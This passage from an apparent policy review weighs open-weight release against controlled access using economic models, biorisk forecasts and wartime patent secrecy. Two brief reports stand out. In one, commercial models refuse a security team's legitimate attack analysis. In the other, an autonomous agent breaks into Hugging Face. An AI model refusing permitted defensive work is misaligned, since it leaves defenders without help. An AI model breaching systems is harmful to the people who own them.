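Here b(t) is the yearly benefit from the model, including privacy, competition and local control, and H(t) is the expected yearly harm. I is a one-time penalty for lasting losses, such as those caused by the inability to recall open weights. The discount rate ρ is 0.35, so a benefit a year from now counts for about 70% of the same benefit today. A defender-first window also has a penalty for each year of delay.

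Opportunistic attackers do a fixed amount of harm each year, which is larger when the weights are open. The harm from sophisticated adversaries depends on how far they are ahead of the defenders. Their lead at time t is

Δ(t) = Δ₀ + u_S X_S(t) − (u_D + ηn) X_D(t).

Δ₀ is their lead at the start. X_S and X_D change from 0 to 1 when adversaries and defenders, respectively, get the capability, and u_S and u_D measure how much it helps them. n is a policy's reach among defenders, and η is the extra protection from wide participation. A volunteer who knows an obscure program may protect it better than a large company's security team would.

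### Who gains from release

Proposition 1 of Commey's paper measures how much access each group has when the developer withholds the model. A year of access counts for less the later it comes, so access that began today and lasted forever would be worth 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. Group i's expected discounted access is

A_i = λ_i / [ρ(λ_i + ρ)].

At the baseline rates, adversaries get 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) = 2.09 years and defenders get 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05) = 1.90 years. Withholding the model therefore gives adversaries an average advantage of about two months, and it gives them some advantage whenever λ_S is greater than λ_D. At the baseline rates, defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

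Withholding delays the adversaries only a little. At the baseline, they still get 73% of the discounted access that immediate release would give them.

Proposition 2 asks how much release adds to each group's expected capability by a given date. By time t, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λ_i t). Release makes access certain, so it adds

u_i e^(−λ_i t).

If the model is equally useful to everyone, with u_i equal to 1, the gains after one year are as follows.

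| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | About 1.00 |

Release adds more to the defenders than to the sophisticated adversaries, because the defenders were less likely to have a substitute. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full capability because they cannot steal or build a substitute, so their λ and their chance of getting the capability without release are both close to zero. After two years, release adds 0.15 to the adversaries and 0.25 to the defenders, but still about 1.00 to the opportunists.

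Whether release does good depends on what each group does with its gain. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm in the defenders' hands as it causes in the adversaries' hands. Release then does net good after one year only if a unit in the opportunists' hands causes less than about a ninth as much harm. Counting the irreversibility of release would make this condition stricter. Opportunists who send fraudulent emails may meet it, but those who spread a virus probably don't.

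Adversaries can also gain more than defenders from a release even when they find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's boundary cases, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ_S = 2 per year and defenders at λ_D = 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After one year, release adds 5e^(−2) = 0.68 to the adversaries and e^(−0.5) = 0.61 to the defenders. Adversaries have an 86% chance of already having a substitute by then, but the model's greater usefulness to them outweighs this.

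### When substitutes make release better

Proposition 3 finds how fast adversaries must get substitutes for release to beat control. It assumes that harm rises in a straight line with the adversaries' lead. Let G be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from today, and L the net loss to society from release if they could never find a substitute. Under control, adversaries still do a fraction λ_S / (λ_S + ρ) of the harm G. Release is better when this fraction is greater than θ = L/G, which means when λ_S is above

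λ_S* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

Suppose G is $10 billion and L is $7 billion. The threshold is then 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 0.82 per year, which corresponds to an average wait of about 15 months. At the baseline rate of 0.95, release is better than control by about $300 million. If adversaries had to wait two years on average, control would be better by about $1.1 billion.

There is no threshold if L is greater than G, because opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses make release worse even if adversaries already have a substitute. There is also no threshold if L is negative, because release would be better even if adversaries could never get a substitute. Commey's Proposition 4 shows that wide participation by defenders generally lowers the threshold, because release brings in more people who can make repairs.

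If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one takes nothing away from it, but release may still be the worse choice. Suppose release would improve defence and other benefits by $3 billion a year and add $2 billion a year of opportunistic misuse. The net gain of $1 billion a year is worth $2.86 billion at Commey's discount rate, so release is better only if it adds less than $2.86 billion in irreversible loss.

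### When a head start is long enough

A defender-first window gives chosen defenders an exclusive advantage only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection and τ the length of the window in years. Proposition 5 gives the chance of success as

[μ / (μ + λ_S)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)].

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat the adversaries if there is no deadline, and the other factor accounts for the deadline. In the baseline, defenders deploy at a rate of 2.5 per year, or in about five months on average. In one of the boundary cases, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries take three months (λ_S = 4).

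| Length of window | Baseline | Slow defenders, fast adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 7% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 11% |

When defenders are slow and adversaries are fast, a one-year window succeeds only about 11% of the time. Making it longer would hardly help, because the adversaries will probably have a substitute by then. Paying for faster repairs would help more. If these defenders could deploy repairs in five months instead of two years, a one-year window would succeed about 38% of the time.

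### What the simulations found

To compare all four policies, Commey replaces the straight line with a curve that gets steeper as the adversaries' lead grows. Yearly harm rises by 0.32 units when the lead grows from −1 to 0, by 0.68 from 0 to 1, and by 0.91 from 1 to 2. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between policies matter.

With the baseline inputs, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, with a welfare of −1.07. Safeguarded open weights come close, at −1.11, followed by controlled access at −1.46 and minimally restricted weights at −1.96. The window's length is close to the two-year maximum that Commey imposed, so it is not a recommendation.

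Safeguards matter even though skilled users can remove them. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. If there were very little misuse to deter, the harm to defenders would outweigh the benefit of the safeguards, and minimally restricted weights would be best.

Commey then varied thirteen inputs together and recorded the best policy at each of 2,048 points spread evenly across the chosen ranges. Commey also used a narrower and a wider set of ranges.

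| Best policy | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

In the narrow ranges, controlled access was best at only 7.7% of points and minimally restricted weights at 0.5%. The share for controlled access is four times as high in the wide ranges because they include more extreme cases, such as heavier opportunistic misuse and slower adversaries.

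These shares are not probabilities. The 43.6% would be the chance that safeguarded open weights are the right choice for a real model only if every combination of inputs within the ranges were equally likely, and Commey chose the ranges to illustrate competing effects, not from data. Some of the margins are also tiny. A defender-first window was best at 642 points, but at 118 of them it was ahead by less than 0.01 units.

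The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was the best option at 2.5% of the points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and at 38.2% in the highest quarter. The share of points where it was best fell only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for how quickly adversaries find substitutes. It fell further, from 31.5% to 6.5%, as the assumed benefits of openness grew. So a good estimate of adversaries' speed would not settle the argument without estimates of misuse and the benefits of openness.

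### How well the assumptions hold

In the model, adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, a single event often gives both groups a substitute. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, anyone could download them on the same day. Propositions 1 and 2 still hold in such cases, because they use each group's waiting time separately, but the simulated harm changes. If shared events happened at a rate of 0.5 a year and the average waits stayed the same, adversaries would spend 0.29 discounted years with a substitute that defenders lacked, instead of 0.45, and controlled access would do slightly less harm than Commey calculates.

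Access in the model is all or nothing, but in practice it comes in degrees. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download it without being able to use it. A substitute may be good at finding flaws but poor at carrying out a whole attack. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), the software built around an open model can greatly improve its performance, so an adversary's capability may grow gradually rather than all at once.

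Controlled access can also fail defenders when they need it. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with an open model on its own computers. This is a single case, but it illustrates a drawback of controlled access that a developer could easily overlook. Commey also tested the effect of delays in putting a newly released model to use. With the other inputs at their baseline, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only if defenders were quicker to use the model than sophisticated adversaries were.

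The inputs are illustrative, but a deployment rate of 2.5 a year implies a median of 101 days, which happens to fall within the 96 to 119 days that *SoK* found for software fixes. But a patch protects people only once they install it. If installation took another 63 days on average, the figure that Landolt and colleagues use for the software sector, the chance that a one-year window succeeds would fall from 70% to about 60%.

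A real defender-first window offers a better test. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations access to its unreleased Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares firms in this group with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, from a baseline of 1.4%.

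This suggests that the defenders found many flaws before attackers did, which a window needs to succeed. It is weaker evidence of how many people the window protected, because Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches. Anthropic also chose the firms, so they may have differed from the other firms in ways the comparison missed.

Mosk found that independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws and had no access to Mythos, moved to code that Mythos had not searched. Those who had worked only on the favoured firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. The window therefore also helped some companies outside the programme, an effect that Commey's model leaves out.

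The assumption about catastrophic losses matters most. Commey takes the one-time loss from irreversibility as given and sets it at 0.38 in the baseline for safeguarded open weights. That is about the same as the loss from seven months of opportunistic misuse without safeguards, which seems far too small for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. With the other inputs unchanged, controlled access is better than immediate safeguarded release if the one-time loss is above about 0.73, and better than every defender-first window of up to two years if it is above about 1.17. Even the wide ranges for this loss stop at 0.90, so the simulations are of little use for judging capabilities whose worst outcomes are many times more harmful than ordinary misuse.

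The discount rate also matters. Commey holds it fixed at 35%, but at 5%, with everything else at the baseline, immediate safeguarded release becomes the best policy. This is because the yearly benefits of openness then count for decades, while the irreversible loss still counts only once. If the loss were modelled as a yearly risk, a low discount rate would make it larger too.

Commey also has the developer commit to a policy at the start, which leaves out the option value of waiting. The developer cannot extend the window if patches are late or cancel the release if the AI model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models a company that can repeatedly choose when to act. Such companies wait, make small reversible changes, and occasionally make a large one that is harder to undo. They do this to manage their reputations, but a developer could use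 the same flexibility to protect the public by tying a public release to evidence that defenders are ready.

### Games between developers, attackers and defenders

In Landolt and colleagues' game, the developer first chooses how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then race over one or more software flaws, and each can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to either find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backwards from a shipped patch.

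If a step has a 25% chance of success each week, it takes four weeks on average. In the paper's estimates, an attacker with Mythos has a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and then a 26% chance each week of building an attack, so doing both takes about seven weeks. A defender with Mythos takes about ten weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly 12 weeks, so giving Mythos to the defender alone lets the patch come out first.

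Giving both sides better models does not help in the same way. When both moved from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to Mythos, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per week, and the defender's welfare hardly changed. When the defender got a head start with Mythos, attacks fell to 0.26 per week. For two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks. Across the four model upgrades that Landolt and colleagues studied, giving the defender some head start was best in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the estimates.

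Those percentages reflect uncertainty about only some of the inputs. The language model GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results while playing five expert personas. There is no public data on what delay costs a developer, so Landolt and colleagues chose a cost from the range in which a window of intermediate length is best. They also assume that the attacker stays one model behind for the whole window. At Commey's baseline rate, sophisticated adversaries would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 24 weeks, and a substitute would end the head start early.

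Developers may have competitive reasons to release a model. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a race in which each developer cares only about its position relative to its strongest rival. Opening a model brings a developer outside help and a better reputation, but rivals can also learn from it. A developer therefore gains from opening its model if the developer benefits more than its strongest rival does.

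Suppose three developers have scores of 100, 90 and 40. If the leader opened its model, each rival would gain 12 points by learning from it, and the leader would gain eight from outside help. Its lead over the second-placed developer would fall from ten points to six. If the last-placed developer opened its model instead, it might gain eight points and each rival only three, because they would have less to learn from it. Its gap to the leader would shrink from 60 points to 55.

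Mladenovic and colleagues leave out misuse and measure social welfare by total scientific progress, so their analysis helps predict which developers will open their models but not whether they should. The prediction still matters to a leading developer considering withholding a model. If lagging developers tend to publish their models, substitutes will keep appearing whatever the leader does, and λ_S in Commey's model will be higher.

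Openness could also slow the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories speed up partly because each hopes to get ahead with findings that the others lack. If every laboratory had to publish its findings immediately, each would have the same chance of winning however much it contributed, so none would have a private reason to hurry. In an example with three laboratories, removing only the contest leaves the share of capability research at 0.33%. Full publication lowers it to 0.06%, the share the laboratories would choose together. This works only if no laboratory withholds research. Laboratories that published only within one country would also need a way to keep their findings from foreign laboratories.

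## Estimates that weigh scientific progress against misuse

Commey's model measures harm in arbitrary units, so it can rank release policies but cannot estimate how many lives or dollars are at stake. Other researchers have tried to estimate those numbers. Most of them study how fast science or AI should advance, or how much to spend on safety, rather than who should receive an idea that already exists. But the answers to both kinds of question depend on how much harm to expect from misuse.

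### A year without science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for a year. The pause would leave later generations slightly poorer and less healthy. It would also delay the *time of perils* by a year, which begins when small groups, or even individuals, become able to engineer deadly new viruses. People would be safer during the extra year, and something else, such as advanced AI, might remove the danger before it arrived.

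Clancy illustrates the trade-off with a parent whose child will arrive just as the perils begin. Let m be the added chance that any given person dies from an engineered virus in a year. Without a pause, the child lives through one more year of danger. If the child dies, there will be no grandchild either, so if each life is worth U, the expected loss is 2mU. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit from the year of science, which raises income by 0.25% in every later year and lengthens life by about 0.26%. The extra income adds about 0.125% to a lifetime's welfare, so science should continue when

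2mU < (0.00125 + 0.0026)U,

or when m is below about 0.2% a year.

The benefits come late because a discovery takes about 20 years to become useful technology in rich countries. Clancy estimates that the technology then takes another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. But an engineered virus could spread everywhere within months. The full model includes this lag, population growth, and a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide. The break-even value of m is then 0.15%, or 0.13% if medical progress gradually slows. That is 11 to 12 million deaths a year at today's population. Covid-19 caused about 10 million in 2021, so a pause would be worthwhile only if the new danger killed slightly more people than that every year.

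When the perils begin makes little difference. Most of the calculations assume they begin in about 15 years. If they began next year, the break-even value in the simpler version of the model would fall only from 0.15% to 0.13%.

### What the forecasters expected

To estimate the size of the danger, Clancy relied on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About half of the 170 participants were *superforecasters*, who had done very well at predicting short-term events, and the rest were specialists in particular risks. They made forecasts alone, then debated within their own group and later in mixed teams, and could revise their answers at each stage. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would soon be resolved and for correctly predicting the other participants' answers.

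In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and biosecurity experts put it at about 10%. Nobody forecast the yearly death rate m itself, so Clancy had to derive it from these answers by assuming how many people such pandemics would kill on average and when the risk would rise. The figures below come from the version of the model in which medical progress slows, and the last row includes extinction.

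| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of death, per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Deaths per year at today's population | 170,000 | 3.1 million |
| Chance of human extinction, per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Good done by $1 of science, compared with giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 | 68 times | 48 times |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better | 19,000 years | 95 years |

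The experts' figure for deaths is about 20 times the superforecasters', but both are less than a third of the break-even value, so the gap doesn't change the answer. With no time of perils, a dollar of science would do 69 times as much good as the gift, so on the experts' forecasts misuse destroys about 30% of the value of science.

### Extinction changes the answer

For extinction the gap is about 140-fold, and here it decides the matter. Let B be the net benefit of a year of science, e the chance of extinction in one extra year of perils, and F the value of everything that would happen after the present era. Science should continue, approximately, when

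B > eF.

Clancy measures F, the value of humanity's future, in years of the whole world's present welfare. On that scale, a year of science is worth only about 11 days on the superforecasters' figures and 8 days on the experts'. If F is 1,000 years, the superforecasters' extinction risk amounts to an expected loss of about 14 hours, less than the benefit, so science should go on. The experts' risk amounts to an expected loss of about 83 days, about ten times what the year of science is worth.

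Many people would say the future is worth more than 95 years, but far fewer have a firm view about whether it is worth more than 19,000. Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Someone with that view should worry about extinction if the experts are right, but probably not if the superforecasters are. People who discount the future would reach these thresholds only if their discount rates were low. If income grows 1% a year, a future like the present is worth 95 years at a discount rate of 1.4% and 19,000 years at 0.05%.

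Several readers of *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, Clancy's summary for an online forum, objected to discounting the distant future at a constant yearly rate, and some preferred a rate that falls over time. One pointed out that discounting at 1% a year implies that people 10,000 years ago should have given up our entire civilisation for a slightly better meal. Another replied that nobody then could have known what would help or harm us, so they were right to choose the meal. The first reader also thought that settling space could multiply the population by 100 to 10,000. If it grew a thousandfold, 19 years of that future would reach the higher threshold.

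It therefore matters a great deal which group to believe. Clancy gives three reasons for preferring the superforecasters. First, the participants who best predicted other people's answers, and so perhaps best understood the opposing arguments, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Second, the most pessimistic participants seemed to be pessimistic about everything. The third of participants most worried about AI put the risk of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third. Finally, in an earlier project, experts' forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022 added up to about 2.75, but apparently only one took place.

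None of these reasons is strong. If the true expected number of attacks was 2.75, there was about a one in four chance of seeing one or none, and small attacks are weak evidence about extinction. General pessimism also doesn't fit the results for natural diseases very well. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters gave a median of 1% for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, slightly more than the biorisk experts' 0.85%. On the other hand, Clancy's data included only 14 biosecurity experts, and people who already fear pandemics may be more likely to make a career of studying them.

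Clancy estimates a 75% chance that the superforecasters are right. If they are wrong, there is a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, so a pause would come too late, and a separate 50% chance that faster science would make people safer by producing defences sooner. Together, these estimates imply about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

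Clancy acknowledges that a 6% chance can still dominate the calculation. Multiplying it by the experts' estimate of extinction risk and adding the superforecasters' much smaller estimate gives a break-even value for the future of roughly 2,000 years, if one ignores the cases in which science reduces the risk. Clancy declines to do this kind of calculation, distrusting models that stray so far from historical experience, and recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals. This seems reasonable advice for someone who funds scientific institutions in general, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to publish one dangerous finding, because that single decision affects both goals.

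### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers a similar bargain for AI, which might make everyone much richer or kill everyone. In the simplest model, AI raises growth to a rate g, and each year of using it brings a probability δ of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Society should keep using the AI as long as

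δv ≤ g.

In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and an average person consumes around $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, using the AI for a year costs the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption and gains 10%, so it is worth doing. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI once v reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

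How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, which economists call log utility, v reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If extra money loses value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even with log utility. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so we can't tell from the model which case applies.

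Longer lives change the result much more than higher incomes do. In Jones's summary of the findings, even quite cautious people would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI also halved ordinary death rates. A selfish person cares only about the total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths would accept less risk.

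### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP as it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

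How much society should spend depends on whether the spending works. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. If future generations are given no value, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of them, and the average was 8.1%. In another 33%, the right amount was zero. Hardly any fell in between, so the real question is whether there is anything useful to buy. Roughly, spending is worthwhile when

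ξTW > 1,

where ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, in years of income. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be nothing.

The 65% depends on the ranges that Jones chose, so it is not the probability that such spending is justified. Nobody has data on what a year's GDP of safety research would achieve. The range for the risk looks conservative compared with AI researchers' opinions, but those opinions vary so widely that they hardly narrow the estimate. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to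 70%. If the range for the risk extends to 10%, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in 86.5% of Jones's simulations.

The danger in these models can come from an AI that escapes human control or from people who misuse AI. For example, Jones imagines someone using a future AI to design an extremely lethal virus whose symptoms take three weeks to appear. Jones says nuclear weapons are manageable because they are rare, and asks the audience to imagine everyone having one.

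Suppose each holder of a weapon has a one in a million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that anyone uses one that year is about one in 110,000 with nine holders and 63% with a million. Nuclear weapons have stayed rare because each one needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rival. A model that could do the hard parts of designing a virus would have no such limit, although making the virus would still take a laboratory. Jones's equations contain one overall probability of disaster, which does not depend on the number of people with access.

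### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people, and how this would change under various assumptions about AI. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

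The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. These estimates are rough, since it is hard to see why a good test score would be more dangerous than actually enabling non-experts to make the virus.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, also asked about safeguards. In the influenza scenario, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies had to keep the weights of their best models closed and prevent users from getting around refusals, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The experts thus expected these measures together to remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

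Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In the institute's next survey, which began after o3 had passed the test, the median was again 0.3%, although a different group answered and the definition was slightly broader. These later forecasts do not support the conclusion that o3's result had raised the risk to 1.5%. When AI passes a test early, people may decide that the test was a poor measure of danger.

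Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 2026 update in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 77 forecasters predicted the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete three core tasks, against 12% of those without it. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16% and 8%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. This somewhat supports Clancy's preference for superforecasters, though it is only one trial.

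Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate would be 0.7% if a later trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. They thus treated a fivefold improvement in laboratory skill as roughly doubling the danger, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill. Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases as human-caused, and better-trained novices would not necessarily have more accidents.

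Forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners. It will not be clear soon whether their estimates of the final risk are any better. The chance of a decade without an epidemic of this kind would be 86% if the true risk were 1.5% a year and 97% if it were 0.3%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. The medians also hide wide disagreement. In the first round of the 2026 survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

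These surveys are more useful for identifying what people disagree about. The forecasters changed their minds when they saw the results of trials measuring what novices achieve in a laboratory, but no trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic or how much the distant future is worth.

### From these estimates to the access rule

Under the access rule, an open release is worthwhile only if honest users gain more from it than other people can expect to lose. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates this loss. If AI increased the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That comes to 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. The median estimates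 of eleven reviewers, five of them superforecasters, were similar.

If one open release caused the whole increase, its honest users would have to gain more than $100 billion a year for the release to be worthwhile, or $1,000 each if there were 100 million of them. The comparison is with hosting the same model under controlled access, so only gains that users could not get that way should count, such as privacy or the freedom to alter the model. If attackers had a good substitute, the release would cause only part of the increase, and the required gain would shrink accordingly.

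The same harm is tiny compared with the benefits of all of science. The 12,000 deaths are about one in 670,000 of the world's population, roughly 1/900 of Clancy's break-even rate. A risk too small to justify slowing science as a whole can still justify restricting one model, because one model provides only a small part of the benefits.

The survey answers on safeguards can serve as a proxy for the effect of screening. In those answers, the safeguards lowered the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, which happens to be the same change that *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* values at $100 billion. But if the typical epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the minimum in the survey, the safeguards would save 850 lives a year, worth about $7 billion at the same price per life. The experts also judged closed weights and DNA screening together. DNA screening also protects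 against users of open models, so an unknown part of the combined benefit comes from closing the weights.

Jones's method can be used to estimate the most that a restriction should cost. If a life is valued at $10 million, a measure that lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion in total. The total includes people who never use AI, because an epidemic could kill them too. If screening users achieved this reduction, it would be worthwhile as long as the inconvenience, lost research and administration cost less than that. The 0.01 figure is only an example, and a real estimate would be no more reliable than the evidence for the risk reduction it assumed.

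Under the 2024 model, a release that leads to new medicines can justify more risk than one that makes rich people slightly richer. Jones notes that people with low incomes have more to gain from growth and would be more willing to gamble on it. If a company in California withholds a model, its caution may therefore suit its neighbours better than it suits farmers in Malawi. But the farmers would also suffer in a pandemic, and they would probably have worse hospitals.

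Clancy's result is an average over all research, so it could include a few very bad cases. Under the experts' forecasts, and leaving out extinction, misuse lowers the value of a dollar spent on science from 69 to 48. Suppose all of this loss came from 1% of discoveries, which were otherwise as useful as the rest. Keeping only those secret would raise the value to about 68, while stopping all science would lower it to zero.

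That assumes someone can pick out the dangerous 1% and keep it secret. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted both in 1955. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to "separate the lions from the lambs", and that secrecy lasts perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that a delay of several years could be quite valuable now, if transformative AI is coming soon.

Clancy also considers the possibility that the scientific literature already contains everything needed to engineer a pandemic, and that attackers lack only AI good enough to help them use it. In that case pausing science would not prevent an attack, and continuing it would be right at any level of danger. But access to the AI would then be the remaining barrier, so the reason for letting science continue would also be a reason to take more care over who receives the most capable models.

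## What past secrecy and disclosure did

Forecasts of misuse rest largely on judgment, but governments, companies and scientists have often had to decide whether to withhold something dangerous, and researchers have measured what followed in a few cases. The most detailed evidence on secrecy comes from American patents in the Second World War, and on disclosure from software flaws.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

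Patents normally require publication, but on 1 July 1940, soon after the fall of France, Congress allowed the US Patent Office to withhold a patent and order secrecy for any invention whose disclosure might harm public safety or defence. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) traces how the office used this power, drawing on the archives of the agencies that advised it. By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, covering about one in 25 patent applications filed during the war. In cryptography and radar, more than 60% of applications filed in the peak year received secrecy orders.

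An inventor who received an order could not disclose the invention without permission. Breaking the order could mean two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order had no end date, and the inventor could not appeal it. Officials from four agencies reviewed the applications. Any one agency could have an application sealed, but all four had to agree before the office would unseal it. One official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place.

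The programme ended abruptly on 30 November 1945, when a general order lifted nearly all the remaining restrictions. By the end of the year fewer than 800 were left, mostly on nuclear energy.

This mass lifting made it possible to measure the effects of secrecy. Gross compared inventions kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly. Because most orders ended together, an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for about five years, while one filed in mid-1945 stayed secret for a few months. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would have made secrecy appear to help invention, because the agencies had picked out the more important inventions. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. The comparison group included 13,131 patents that the agencies had reviewed but left open. Gross excluded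 patents from the atomic bomb project, since most of them stayed secret after 1945.

### What secrecy cost later inventors

The table shows how much longer secret patents took to issue than others in the same field. It also compares their chance of ever being cited with that of patents the agencies had reviewed and left open. Contractors are firms and universities that did research for the government's wartime science office.

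| Year filed | Extra wait for the patent | Difference in chance of citation, non-contractors | Difference in chance of citation, contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 points | +4.8 points |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 points | −0.2 points |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 points | +3.2 points |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 points | +0.8 points |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 points | +2.4 points |
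| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 points | +3.2 points |

For non-contractors' patents, the chance of being cited differed by 12.9 percentage points between 1940 and 1945, or about 15% of the 86% average. The estimates for single years are imprecise, and only 1943 and 1945 differ clearly from 1940. Neither contractors' patents nor the full sample show this trend, so the 15% figure does not apply to the programme as a whole.

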